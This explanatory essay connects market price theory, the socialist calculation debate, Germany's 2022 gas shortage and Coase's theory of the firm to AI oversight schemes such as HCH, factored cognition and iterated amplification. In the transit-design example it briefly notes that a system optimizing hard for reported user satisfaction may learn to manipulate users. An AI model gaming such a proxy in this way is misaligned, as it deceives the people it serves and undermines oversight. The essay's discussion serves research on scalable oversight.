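# Market prices as coordination of dispersed knowledge, and what they show about dividing up problems nobody understands

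## The argument from markets and the system it is meant to support

A market economy matches the plans of millions of people who mostly never meet. Farmers, miners, shippers and shopkeepers each decide their own small part, and goods arrive in roughly the quantities that buyers want, although nobody plans the whole. Economists have argued since the 1920s about how this works and when it fails. Some AI researchers have since taken an interest because they want to know whether many limited workers, human or artificial, could solve a problem that none of them understands, and the market looks like a case where this already happens.

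The best-known illustration is *I, Pencil*, a short essay narrated by a pencil, in which Leonard Read (1958) claimed that no single person knows how to make one. Read ran the Foundation for Economic Education, an American organisation that promotes free markets. He chose an ordinary product, the Mongol 482 made by Eberhard Faber, at a time when American factories made about one and a half billion pencils a year.

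Read's evidence is a long list of inputs. Loggers fell cedar in northern California and Oregon, and a mill in San Leandro cuts it into slats. The graphite comes from Ceylon and the clay from Mississippi. The metal band needs zinc and copper, and the eraser needs rapeseed oil and Italian pumice. Producing each of these takes tools, ships and meals for the workers, all with inputs of their own. Read goes as far as the coffee pickers of Brazil, where he expects readers to object. The objection would be reasonable, since an engineer who can buy graphite and cedar ready for use probably does know how to turn them into a pencil. The claim that no single person knows how to make a pencil holds only if "making" includes making the inputs, and the inputs of the inputs. In that sense it is hard to dispute, and it applies to the president of the pencil company as much as to the miner. These people also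 don't share a goal. The miner digs graphite to earn the things he wants, and he may never have seen a pencil.

Read concluded that governments should leave people free to produce and trade. The argument about problem solving relies on his observation but not on this political conclusion. It also requires an explanation of what makes the miner's output fit the factory's needs, which Read hardly provides because he simply credits the "Invisible Hand".

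The usual explanation is prices. If pencil makers want 100 tonnes of graphite a month at $20 a kilo and the mines offer only 60, some makers go short and bid more. At $25 the makers want 80 tonnes and the mines offer 80, so $25 is the *market-clearing price*, at which the amount people want to buy equals the amount on offer. If a mine then floods and the price rises to $30, a pencil maker who has never heard of the flood sees costs rise and profits shrink, and uses less graphite. The maker is responding to *price feedback*, the signal a participant gets from prices, profits and losses about how its choices fit with everyone else's. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), gave prices this role in an economy of *dispersed knowledge*, meaning facts about costs, needs and local conditions that many people hold in fragments and nobody gathers in one place.

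With that in hand, the argument from markets runs as follows.

1. Market economies solve problems of production and supply that no participant understands as a whole.
2. They do it by dividing the work. Each participant settles a small local question, and prices bring the local answers into line.
3. So a group can solve a problem that exceeds the understanding of every one of its members.
4. A tree of workers, in which each worker answers a small question and passes the answer up, also divides a problem among limited participants.
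5. So such a tree might solve problems too large for any of its workers, with nobody at the top who comprehends the solution.

The argument from markets has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version uses the market as a counterexample to the view that a solution always requires a mind that grasps it, since markets produce pencils even though no one person knows how to make one. The strong version takes the market as evidence that a tree of question-answerers will probably work, which depends on whether the tree shares whatever makes markets succeed.

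Research on AI contains both halves of the argument, though not always together. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) apply Hayek's idea to software. They propose to coordinate AI agents, each with partial information and a limited budget for computation, as a market coordinates people, "without global awareness". However, their agents pay one another and do not form a tree of questions. To support the tree, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point instead to human organisations, which they say often do much better than individuals. Organisations usually have managers, so they are a less striking example than the pencil, but they look more like the system they want to build.

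### HCH and the question tree

The idealised form of that tree is *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined in January 2016. HCH is the entire process of a person, called Hugh, consulting a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Each answer is therefore what a copy of Hugh would say, and that copy can consult further copies, who can consult others in turn. Nobody can build HCH as defined, because it requires perfect imitation and places no limit on the number of copies. Christiano meant it as a precise way of specifying what a person would conclude with far better means of reflection than any person has. He acknowledged from the start that it had many problems, and critics have since raised others.

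The general technique is *recursive question answering*, in which a worker answers a question by asking other workers subquestions, and they may do the same. It is a kind of *task decomposition*, which means splitting a problem into smaller ones, solving those, and combining the results.

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a research organisation that tested such schemes, illustrates the scale. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes by their own clocks but return their answers immediately. One layer of assistants provides about 25 hours of thought. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the total exceeds 2,500 hours, and a third layer raises it above 250,000, more than a century of full-time work, though no one has thought for longer than 15 minutes. These totals don't establish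 whether 250,000 hours divided this way can achieve what one person does in a few years of continuous study.

A small case shows the mechanics. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?", with "What is 300 × 5019?" as one of the subquestions. One way to fill in the rest is this:

- What is 351 × 5019?
  - What is 300 × 5019?
    - What is 3 × 5019?
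  - What is 50 × 5019?
    - What is 5 × 5019?

This branching record is a *question tree*. The root is the original question, and the leaves are questions that workers answer without asking others. The worker at the first leaf replies 15,057, and the worker above adds two zeros and sends up 1,505,700. On the other branch, the leaf worker replies 25,095, and the worker above adds one zero and sends up 250,950. The root worker notices that 351 is 300 plus 50 plus 1, adds 5,019 to the two answers, and replies 1,761,669. The worker who multiplied 5,019 by 3 did not know that the original problem involved 351. The root worker did no long multiplication and relied on the two figures from below. If either figure is wrong, the final answer is wrong too, unless the root worker thinks to check.

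Arithmetic is an easy case because everyone already knows a rule for dividing up the problem. Most questions of interest have no such rule, so the workers themselves have to find a way to divide them up.

### Passing notes and calling for help

Recursion is only one way to combine short efforts. Ought separates it from *iteration*, in which workers take turns at the same problem and leave notes for whoever comes next. If H stands for a worker with 15 minutes and x for the task, three rounds of iteration go as follows:

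first note = H(x, two calls left, blank note)

second note = H(x, one call left, first note)

answer = H(x, no calls left, second note)

The first worker receives the task and an empty starting note, and is told that two calls remain. The second gets the task and whatever the first one wrote. The third reads the second worker's notes and gives the final answer. For the multiplication, the first might write down 300 × 5019, the second might add the product for 50, and the third would finish the sum.

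In recursion, a worker can call other workers while the task is still open:

answer = H(x, H with a limit of n calls)

Here n is the maximum number of calls in the whole tree, and HCH is the limiting case with no maximum. A practical version must ration the calls. Ought uses a budget, and each worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of the remaining budget that subquestion may use.

Iteration and recursion limit workers' understanding in different ways. Under iteration, every worker sees the original task, but their understanding is limited by the notes, which must be short enough for the next person to read and extend within 15 minutes. Under recursion, most workers never see the original task and must answer a question without knowing what it is for. Their position is much closer to that of the graphite miner, which is why the argument from markets applies to recursion.

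Both arrangements have trouble with material that is too big to hand over, such as a book or a list with a million entries. Ought handles this with *pointers*, labels that stand for a piece of data. A worker can pass a label on without reading the data, or open it and look at one part. With pointers, both iteration and recursion are computationally universal, meaning that in principle they can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. So if a question tree fails on some problem, the reason will be that workers with a few minutes each could not find the right program, or could not carry it out without mistakes.

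### Why AI researchers want it

The practical motive is supervision, because developers need some signal of how well an AI system does in order to train it. Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can check an image label by looking at it. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that no individual can perform them or take in enough of the relevant information to judge someone else's performance. Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

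The paper's example of such a task is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. People's snap judgments may be far from the best ones. Waiting to see how a design turns out would give better information, but each new observation takes ten years. A developer could instead use a quick measure that usually goes along with success, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimizes hard for that measure may learn to manipulate the users. Another option is to decompose the task. One worker compares usefulness, another compares costs, and others search for risks. Each of these tasks is split again, down to questions like how often the service will break down or what comparable projects cost. The paper has a person at the top weigh the answers against one another, partly because that step requires value judgments as well as facts.

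Their training method, *iterated amplification*, turns this into a loop. A person H answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI model X. The developers then train X to predict the answers that H and the copies produce together. At first X responds at random and H does all the work. Once X has learned to answer simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, so HCH is a natural picture of the method's goal.

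The method needs less from teamwork than a company does. Christiano and colleagues note that the copies need not be efficient, because X still has something to learn from even if ten of them together do only 10 per cent better than one. The copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no careers to advance or rival interests to protect. All of this assumes that the subanswers help at all, which the 2018 paper argues but does not demonstrate for tasks beyond human scale. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

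The need has grown more pressing because AI systems now produce work faster than people can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a prediction by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if reviewers cannot keep pace with the code Claude writes. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, it also becomes harder for people to confirm that a system's solutions are correct and have no unforeseen problems as its abilities further exceed theirs.

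Researchers call attempts to close this gap *scalable oversight* or *amplified oversight*. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the aim as using AI to extend the reach of human judgement. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), most proposals rely on decomposition and assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. That is a strong assumption, because some pieces of a vague problem will be vague themselves. For decomposition to be useful, the same paper requires only that each piece be easier to judge than the whole.

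### What "no global understanding" can mean

The phrase covers at least three kinds of ignorance, and the argument from markets can slide between them.

Saying that nobody understands a problem may mean that nobody knows all the facts. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) attributes to Hayek the point that no single mind ever has all the knowledge that a rational allocation of resources would require, and that prices let people coordinate without an overview. This kind of ignorance can be harmless. For example, a team of workers can sort a list of a million entries by comparing two at a time. None of them reads the entire list, but a programmer who knows the sorting rule can prove that the result will be in order.

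A different possibility is that nobody understands the solution, meaning that nobody can explain why it is right and another would be wrong. More facts may not help with that. The person at the root of the transit tree could have every subanswer on file and still be unable to explain why together they support one design. In the pencil example, the equivalent would be explaining why factories make this many pencils, why they use cedar rather than another wood, and why the graphite comes from Ceylon rather than somewhere nearer. Pencils can reach the shops without anyone being able to explain this.

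Finally, people may fail to understand the procedure that produces the solution. Traders can buy and sell without any theory of prices. Hayek, quoted by Jonathan Ree in the *London Review of Books*, described the market as a process in which the individual plays a part "which he can never fully ...". The designers of a question tree understand more of their procedure, because they write the rules about who may ask whom and what each worker sees. But they do not know how a worker comes up with a good subquestion, and Ought treats the human worker's brain as a black box. Iterated amplification makes the procedure even harder to understand. Training keeps the answers and discards the tree, so the finished model, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, may solve a task in a totally different way from the decomposition used to train it.

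Read's pencil is the plainest case of ignorance about facts. The hope for HCH concerns ignorance about solutions, because people would be accepting an answer whose justification is too large for any of them to follow. They would be trusting the procedure and would need a reason to trust it, whether an understanding of why it works or a long record of its results.

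## Prices and dispersed knowledge: the dispute over planning, 1920–1945

Economists worked out much of what they know about prices while arguing over socialism. After the First World War, many socialists in Central Europe wanted the community to own the mines, factories and railways, and a central office to decide what each should produce. The Austrian economist Otto Neurath expected such an office to manage without money, planning in physical quantities such as tonnes of coal and hours of labour. His critics asked how the office could tell a good plan from a wasteful one.

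### Calculation without prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not calculate how best to use its resources. He opposed socialism, but he conceded that planners might know exactly which goods people most urgently wanted. He also expected consumer goods to have prices, because citizens would trade their rations, with beer drinkers and teetotallers swapping drinks. But the community would own all the iron, machines and factory buildings, so nobody would trade them, and Mises thought the resulting lack of prices would be fatal to planning.

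In his example, planners must decide whether to build a new railway and which of several routes to choose. The line would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building and running it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. With prices, the planners can subtract the costs from the savings. Without prices, they have a list of physical savings and a list of resources used, and no common unit for comparing them. They can still issue an order, but it will rest on what Mises calls "vague estimates". A person at the root of a question tree faces much the same difficulty when weighing an answer about usefulness against another about cost.

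Followers of Marx proposed hours of labour as the missing unit. Mises objected with an example of two goods, P and Q, that each take ten hours to produce. P takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, while Q takes nine hours and one unit, and each unit of the material takes an hour to obtain. The goods are equal in labour hours, but P uses twice as much of the material, so if the material is scarce, the community gives up more to make P. Mises also saw no way to decide how many hours of simple work equal one hour of skilled work without looking at what people will pay for the products.

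He made one exception, for an economy in which nothing ever changed, since planners there could repeat the last pattern of production the market had left. But real conditions change all the time, and then, he wrote, "there is only groping in the dark".

The essay makes a strong case that planners need some common measure of how scarce each input is. Mises went further, claiming that such a measure can arise only where private owners trade. If a state coal trust sells to a state iron trust, he said, no real price can form, because neither trust owns what it trades. He gave little argument for this second claim, and his socialist critics concentrated on it.

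### Prices by trial and error

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had described a planned economy as a system of equations. If planners knew what every producer could make and what every consumer wanted, solving the equations would give them a value for each input without a market. Barone thought nobody could do this in practice.

*On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936) proposed a way for planners to set prices without solving the equations. Oskar Lange was a Polish socialist economist who liked the mathematical economics of his opponents. In his scheme, as Jacek Kochanowicz summarises it in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, consumers buy what they like in ordinary shops, and a Central Planning Board announces a price for every input. Managers of state enterprises treat these prices as fixed, pick the cheapest method of production, and expand output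 until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of an input when enterprises want more of it than there is, and lowers the price when stocks pile up. After enough rounds, the board should arrive at market-clearing prices.

Lange even claimed that his system would have some advantages over capitalism. Incomes would be more equal because nobody would live off capital, and the board could plan long-term investment without following every passing change of opinion about the future. He suggested putting up a statue of Mises in the board's great hall because Mises had made socialists take the problem seriously.

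Abba Lerner, who had been writing on the economics of socialism since 1934, took Lange's side. Hayek credits him with stressing that prices act as incentives, leading people who pursue their own interest to do what serves everyone. By this point the socialists had accepted that planners need prices, but they disagreed with Mises about whether an office could set them.

Hayek answered Lange in 1940. By Kochanowicz's account, his objections concerned the managers. He asked why they would look hard for the cheapest method and what would stop them from cheating. The state would need many inspectors. To judge a manager's choice, an inspector would have to work out what all the other methods would have cost, which is the knowledge the manager was there to provide.

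Economists have often said that Lange and Lerner won this exchange. Boettke (2017), in *Hayek's Epistemic Liberalism*, considers this view a misunderstanding of what economics had been about since Adam Smith. Soviet history does not settle the matter. Yuri Maltsev, an economist who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, counts 22 million prices set by the Soviet government. But officials allocated goods by command and did not follow Lange's scheme of adjusting prices until shortages disappeared. The Soviet shortages are therefore good evidence against planning by command but much weaker evidence against trial and error.

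### What no planner is given

Hayek's deeper objection concerned knowledge. In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), he complained that economists had described equilibrium as a state in which everyone's plans fit together, then assumed that people had the knowledge this requires. He thought the problem was to explain how people acquire that knowledge.

Hayek's 1945 essay gives examples of this dispersed knowledge. A shipper makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. An estate agent knows which houses are free this week. Someone in a factory knows that a machine stands idle in the afternoons. None of this is scientific knowledge, and much of it is out of date within days. Hayek thought the planners overlooked it because they underestimated how often conditions change. A factory keeps going because people make small adjustments every day, such as finding another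 supplier when the usual one fails to deliver.

People also cannot easily send such facts to a central office. Clerks produce statistics by lumping together things that differ in place, quality and other respects, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. So Hayek wanted to leave the decision to the "man on the spot". But that man knows very little about the economy beyond his own surroundings. He needs some summary of what is going on elsewhere, which Hayek thought prices supply.

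In the essay, Hayek also disputed Joseph Schumpeter's claim that when consumers value finished goods, they thereby value the inputs. On Schumpeter's account, if people value bread, the value of flour and ovens follows. Hayek replied that a conclusion follows only for someone who knows all the premises. The value of flour depends on how much flour there is and what else people can do with it, and nobody has all those facts together. An economist who writes down the equations can prove that the facts determine an answer, but the proof doesn't help anyone find it when the facts are spread over a million people.

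### The tin example

Hayek uses a shortage of tin to illustrate how prices work. Either a source of supply fails or somebody discovers a profitable new use for the metal. The price rises and other users cut back, as the pencil makers did when the graphite mine flooded. Some switch to another material, which makes that material scarcer, so its users start looking for substitutes too. Most of the people who make these changes never learn what caused the shortage.

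A user learns from the higher price that tin has become harder to get compared with other things, and by how much. The user does not learn from it whether a mine closed or a new use appeared, where this happened, who now needs tin more urgently, or how long the shortage will last. Many decisions don't depend on these details. If a factory can do without a tonne of tin for less than the tonne now costs, it should do so, whatever the cause of the shortage. The factory also has a reason to act, because ignoring the price would cost it money. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* describes a price as both a message and a motivation.

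To illustrate the gain with invented numbers, suppose that supply falls from 100 tonnes to 80 and there are three users. The cost of saving a tonne here means the expense of doing without it, minus its old price.

| User | Uses now | Can save | Cost per tonne saved | Saves if price rises by $5,000 | Saves under equal cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 tonnes | 15 tonnes | $2,000 | 15 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
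| B | 30 tonnes | 10 tonnes | $5,000 | 5 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| C | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | $20,000 | none | 4 tonnes |
| Total cost | | | | $55,000 | $130,000 |

If the price of tin rises by $3,000 a tonne, A saves its 15 tonnes and B and C use as much as before. The three together want 85 tonnes but only 80 are available, so a buyer who can't get enough bids more. If the price rises by $6,000, B also saves all ten of its tonnes, demand drops to 75, and sellers with unsold tin have to lower their prices. At a rise of $5,000 the market clears, with A saving 15 tonnes for $30,000 and B saving 5 for $25,000. If a ministry instead orders everyone to cut by a fifth, C must save four tonnes, which alone costs $80,000.

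At exactly $5,000, B does not care whether it saves a tonne or buys it, so the price alone does not make B save five tonnes rather than none or ten. B saves five because of how much tin is left. The $55,000 is much less than what the shortage costs the three users. They pay an extra $5,000 on each of the 80 tonnes they still buy, so $400,000 passes from them to the sellers. C does not change its production and pays $100,000 more. The cheapest adjustment for everyone together could still put C out of business.

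A planner who had the table could find the same allocation in a minute by listing the possible savings from cheapest to most expensive and taking them in order until they total 20 tonnes. Getting the table is harder. If A knows that its answer will decide how much tin it loses, it has a strong incentive to report a cost of $30,000 a tonne. B may not know its cost, because nobody there had a reason to look for savings while tin was cheap.

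Lange's board would not need the table, however. It could raise the official price by $1,000 at a time and stop when the users ordered no more than 80 tonnes, which would also happen at $5,000. The tin example is therefore a good argument against rationing but a poor one against Lange, and the case against him has to rest on complications that the example omits. Tonnes of tin differ in purity, location and delivery date, and a board that sets one price for all of them ignores those differences. The managers of A and B must care enough about costs to look for savings. And a real board would have to adjust millions of prices at once, each of which affects the others. In the 1950s economists took up the mathematical question of whether such a process ever reaches stable prices, which applies as much to markets as to boards.

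### Germany without Russian gas

Germany went through something close to the tin story in 2022. It had been buying about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, and after the invasion of Ukraine that February, Germans argued about what would happen if the supply stopped. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) compare the forecasts with the outcome in *The Power of Substitution*. Two of them had helped write one of the forecasts, so they were not neutral judges. That forecast put the first-year loss at 1 to 3 per cent of output. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put it at 6 to 12 per cent or slightly more. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

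The forecasters disagreed mostly about *substitution*, the ability of firms and households to replace gas with something else. If every product needs gas in a fixed proportion, losing 20 per cent of the gas means losing 20 per cent of output. Even a little flexibility changes this dramatically. In the simplest version of the calculation, with output before the cut set to 1, output afterwards is

[0.01 × g^(−19) + 0.99]^(−1/19)

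where g is the fraction of gas still available and 0.01 is the share of gas in the cost of production. The 19 comes from an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.05, which means that when gas becomes 10 per cent dearer relative to other inputs, firms use only about half a per cent less of it relative to those inputs. With g at 0.8, the formula gives 0.973, a loss of 2.7 per cent. The loss is small because gas is such a small part of total cost that firms can afford to replace some of it even at great expense.

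Russia began to reduce the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it completely at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20 per cent less gas than in the same months of the previous three years. Industry cut its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. German output grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by close to 20 per cent. Production in the rest of industry declined only slightly, although pessimists had expected the damage to spread down the supply chain from glass to bottles to medicines.

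The disruption from expensive gas did not spread, because firms could substitute at every stage. BASF uses a lot of gas to make ammonia in Ludwigshafen. When gas became expensive, it made less ammonia there and brought in more from abroad, including from its own plants in the United States, where gas was much cheaper. German firms that bought the ammonia did not have to find a substitute for gas. Hayek described this kind of chain, in which substitutes have substitutes of their own.

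The case also illustrates what can happen when a planner asks users for their costs. German ministers took advice mainly from the companies that used the most gas, which said they could save almost none in the short run. But by July 2022 BASF was telling investors that it could keep its Ludwigshafen plant running on half its maximum gas demand. Moll and colleagues suspect lobbying, since a government that feared a cut-off would be less likely to risk the companies' cheap gas. More charitably, they suggest that an engineer may be right that a given furnace cannot run on anything else but wrong about the economy, because other firms can expand, import or make a different product.

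Prices did not cause all of this, though. Households had started to save gas in March 2022, before the higher wholesale prices had reached most of their bills. In a published comment on Moll and colleagues' paper, James Hamilton suspects that many Germans felt a civic duty to use less when they saw the tanks on the news. If he is right, they were responding to the cause of the shortage, which the tin users in Hayek's example did not need to know. Among industrial users, higher prices went together with lower consumption, but Moll and colleagues warn that this does not prove that one caused the other.

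Hamilton also points out that the simple formula assumes all workers and machines stay in use, which rules out a recession. Germany had been re-exporting much of its imported gas, and most of the adjustment in his figures came from a fall in those exports. He rightly regards this as substitution too, but it means that some of the saving happened elsewhere in Europe. Mild weather explains less than 13 per cent of Germany's reduced gas use in 2022.

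The state's most interesting contribution was its "gas price brake", which, despite its name, paid households a fixed sum and did not lower the price of gas. For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a price rise from 5 to 25 cents raises the bill from €500 to €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would cut the bill to €1,200, but the household would then save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it did without. The German government instead paid 80 per cent of past use multiplied by the gap between the market price and 12 cents, which comes to €1,040 for this household. Its bill is then €1,460 if its use stays the same, and it still saves 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cuts. In the tin example, a similar payment could keep C in business without weakening anyone's reason to save tin.

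Other measures had less to do with prices or worked against them. EU governments agreed to aim for a 15 per cent reduction in gas use. Germany hurried to build terminals for liquefied gas, but that winter they supplied only about 3 per cent of earlier consumption. The German government also cut the sales tax on gas from 19 to 7 per cent, which made it less worthwhile to save gas. The episode supports Hayek's claim that users can find savings that a central authority cannot see, but it gives much less support to the idea that they can do so knowing only the price.

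### Buyers who guess the next price

The users in the tin example treat the price as information about current scarcity. Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, in *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), object that people who read prices as signals may also use them to guess what will happen next. If a rising price suggests that tin is running out, it may be sensible to buy more, which pushes the price up further.

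Suppose that B, one of the same three users, concludes after the first rise of $5,000 that the increase will soon reach $10,000. It saves its ten tonnes in production, as before, but buys ten tonnes for its warehouse. Demand is now 35 tonnes from A, 30 from B and 20 from C, five more than the supply. A and B have no savings left to make, so the price climbs until the increase reaches $10,000 and B no longer expects a profit from storing tin. If B takes the climb as evidence and raises its forecast, the increase can reach $20,000, and C will start giving up tin that it badly needs while B adds to its stocks. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but an observer who looked only at the price would conclude that a second mine had closed.

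Storage isn't always harmful. In 2022 Germany put extra gas into storage, equal to about 10 per cent of its previous consumption. This added to demand in the middle of a shortage, but it was a reasonable precaution before a winter without Russian gas. Whether a stockpile helps depends on whether the shortage will get worse, and that depends on its cause, which can't be learned from the price.

In the year before the invasion, for example, European gas prices rose from below €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to almost €150 that December. According to Moll and colleagues, Russia was withholding gas, and its state company Gazprom kept the German storage sites it controlled almost empty. Few people noticed at the time, and commentators offered technical, commercial and legal explanations. The price correctly reflected the scarcity of gas, but a buyer who knew that the seller was deliberately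 creating the scarcity would have had reason to look for other suppliers months earlier.

Hayek's claim that users need not know the cause therefore holds best for small decisions that are easy to reverse. It holds less well for decisions to build a terminal or fill a warehouse, which require people to form a view about the future.

### Could AI replace the price system?

The argument about planning returns whenever computers improve. In his foreword to Mises's essay, Maltsev recalls the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and consistent plan for the coming year. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) defended planning in hours of labour, the unit Mises had rejected, and argued that better algorithms and hardware had made the calculations feasible.

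In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether Hayek would have been happy with central planning if the planners had enough computing power. In *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, Albrecht (2023) replied that computing power is irrelevant. He cites proofs from 1974 and 1982 that no arrangement can reach an efficient outcome with less communication than a competitive market. At best, a planner with a supercomputer could imitate the market, and people would have to trust the planner not to misuse the information.

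This is less decisive than it sounds. The proofs count the messages participants need to confirm a set of prices, but don't show how anyone finds those prices. If computers make messages very easy to send, needing fewer of them is little advantage. Albrecht's other argument seems stronger where it concerns knowledge nobody can put into a message. People often can't say what they would pay for something until they face the choice, and nobody could have told a planner how much they wanted an iPhone before it existed.

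Hayek himself had moved in this direction. In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, he described competition as a way of finding out facts that nobody would otherwise know. In the tin example, B's costs already exist and the price only has to reveal them. But when a firm launches a new product, nobody knows whether customers will buy it until the firm tries to sell it.

*AI won't fix central planning*, a recent essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog, makes a related argument. In lines that one reader quotes, it says that an economy depends on people's expectations, which change as soon as a planner intervenes, so the planner has no fixed object to model. The reader objects that this would be different if the planner could keep updating itself. The essay also claims that AI is good at chess but bad at complicated social reasoning. Another reader answers that such predictions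 have fared badly over the past decade, and it would indeed be unwise to rest the case for markets on a current weakness of AI.

The more serious replies to the essay defend something less than total planning. One reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog grants that complete central planning may be impossible but thinks governments could use sensors, machine vision and language models to do ten times as much planning as they do now, though the results might be very bad. Another accepts the argument against a single plan but thinks AI could still make society far more centralised, less like an ant colony and more like a body, and attributes a similar view to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig. A third notes that markets leave out things like clean air and safety, so somebody has to work out a price for them anyway, and AI might help.

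AI weakens part of Hayek's argument. He said that people could not pass on facts about idle machines and half-empty ships in a form that a central office could use, but sensors and language models can now collect many such facts without reducing them to statistics. AI helps less when companies have a reason to misreport. German industry said in March 2022 that it could not save gas, and a language model that read all its statements would have found that same claim. Some facts do not exist until someone tries something, so an AI planner would have to run trials, offering goods at various prices and watching what people buy, which would make it a faster version of Lange's board.

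Such a planner could learn a great deal from existing prices, but these come from the trade it is supposed to replace. Mises made a similar point about the state-owned enterprises of his day. He thought they could keep sensible accounts because they bought and sold in an economy full of private firms, and he did not expect their success to last if the state took over everything else. Readers discussing planning by AI on the Cosmos Institute's blog bring up Amazon and Walmart, which plan on an enormous scale but buy nearly everything they need at market prices.

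## Firms, bankruptcy and memory inside markets, 1937 onwards

Like Amazon and Walmart, even a bakery with four employees settles most of its daily work by instruction rather than by price. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if prices coordinate so well. Economists of the time said that the economic system "works itself", with labour and materials moving to wherever they fetch the highest price. Coase pointed out that a worker who moves from one department of a factory to another does so because a manager tells him to. He borrowed the economist D. H. Robertson's description of firms as "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation.

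### Why firms give orders

Coase answered that using prices has costs. Buyers have to find out the going prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. Economists now call these *transaction costs*. Production without firms is still possible, and Coase mentions weavers in the Lancashire cotton industry who could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit. But suppose 20 people in a pencil factory worked on those terms, each renting a bench and buying half-finished pencils from whoever did the previous step. If any two of them might have to deal with each other, there are 190 possible agreements, and a change in the design could disrupt many of them. An employer needs 20 agreements, one with each worker.

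An employment contract leaves out more than most contracts do. The worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for a wage, and the employer fills in the details later. This suits an employer who knows in January that the factory will need a machinist in June, but not what the machinist will have to fix. Graphite is easier to order in advance because the buyer can specify the grade and the delivery date. Coase therefore expected open-ended contracts to matter more for labour than for goods.

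The American economist Frank Knight had offered a different explanation, based on uncertainty, in which confident people guarantee a wage to cautious ones and insist on directing their work in return. Coase agreed that firms would probably not arise without uncertainty, but he did not think it explained why employers direct workers, because people with better judgement can sell it as advice and a contractor can receive a guaranteed sum without anyone directing the job. He also imagined a system in which businesses bought all their knowledge as they needed it, which comes close to a market in answers. On his theory, the obstacle would be the cost of arranging each purchase.

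Coase also had to explain why the whole economy is not one firm. He thought that as a firm grows, managing it becomes more expensive and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and machines, especially when the firm's activities are far apart or unlike one another. A firm should therefore expand until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the job to another firm. Suppose a pencil company spends $10,000 a year on finding, bargaining with and checking a supplier of metal bands, and could make the bands as cheaply as the supplier does. If a band department would cost $6,000 a year to manage, the company should make its own bands. But if the company already runs a sawmill, a zinc smelter and a graphite mine, adding the band department may cost $15,000 a year in management and mistakes, and it should buy the bands instead. Cheaper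 communication can move this boundary either way, because a telephone makes it easier both to manage distant departments and to deal with distant suppliers.

In the dispute over planning, Coase therefore took the unusual position that a competitive economy has an "optimum" amount of planning. People set up firms where instructions work better than prices, and an owner who organises badly can go back to buying on the market. A national planning office has no such option once it has replaced the market. Even so, the planning inside firms counts against the idea that prices do all the coordinating.

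Herbert Simon, an American who worked on both economics and AI, thought that economists overstated the role of markets. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he suggested that modern industrial societies are better described as organisational economies than as market economies. Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020) quotes from the essay's best-known passage, in which a visitor from Mars views Earth through a telescope that reveals social structure. Firms appear as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them, and most of what the visitor sees is green.

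Simon also thought that transaction costs only partly explain what happens inside firms. He wanted to add authority and *identification*, employees' tendency to adopt the organisation's aims as their own. A clerk who identifies with the company will do useful things that no contract mentions. Suresh Naidu, introducing the essay in *What Simon Says*, describes a world that runs on networks, norms and rules of thumb.

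### Where the understanding sits

Although nobody in Read's story understands the whole supply chain, each firm has people who thoroughly understand their own part of it. People in a pencil factory know how hot the kiln should be, which glue holds, which grade of graphite to order and how to recognise a bad shipment. The boundaries between parts mostly fall where one firm can describe, price and inspect what it buys from another.

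These parts are big. A factory whose 500 employees each work 2,000 hours a year uses a million hours of labor, four times the total for Ought's tree with three layers of assistants. Its employees also return each day, remember what went wrong the day before, and can ask a colleague in person what she meant. The traders in Read's story are mostly companies, so the pencil is weak evidence that work can be divided into pieces as small as 15 minutes.

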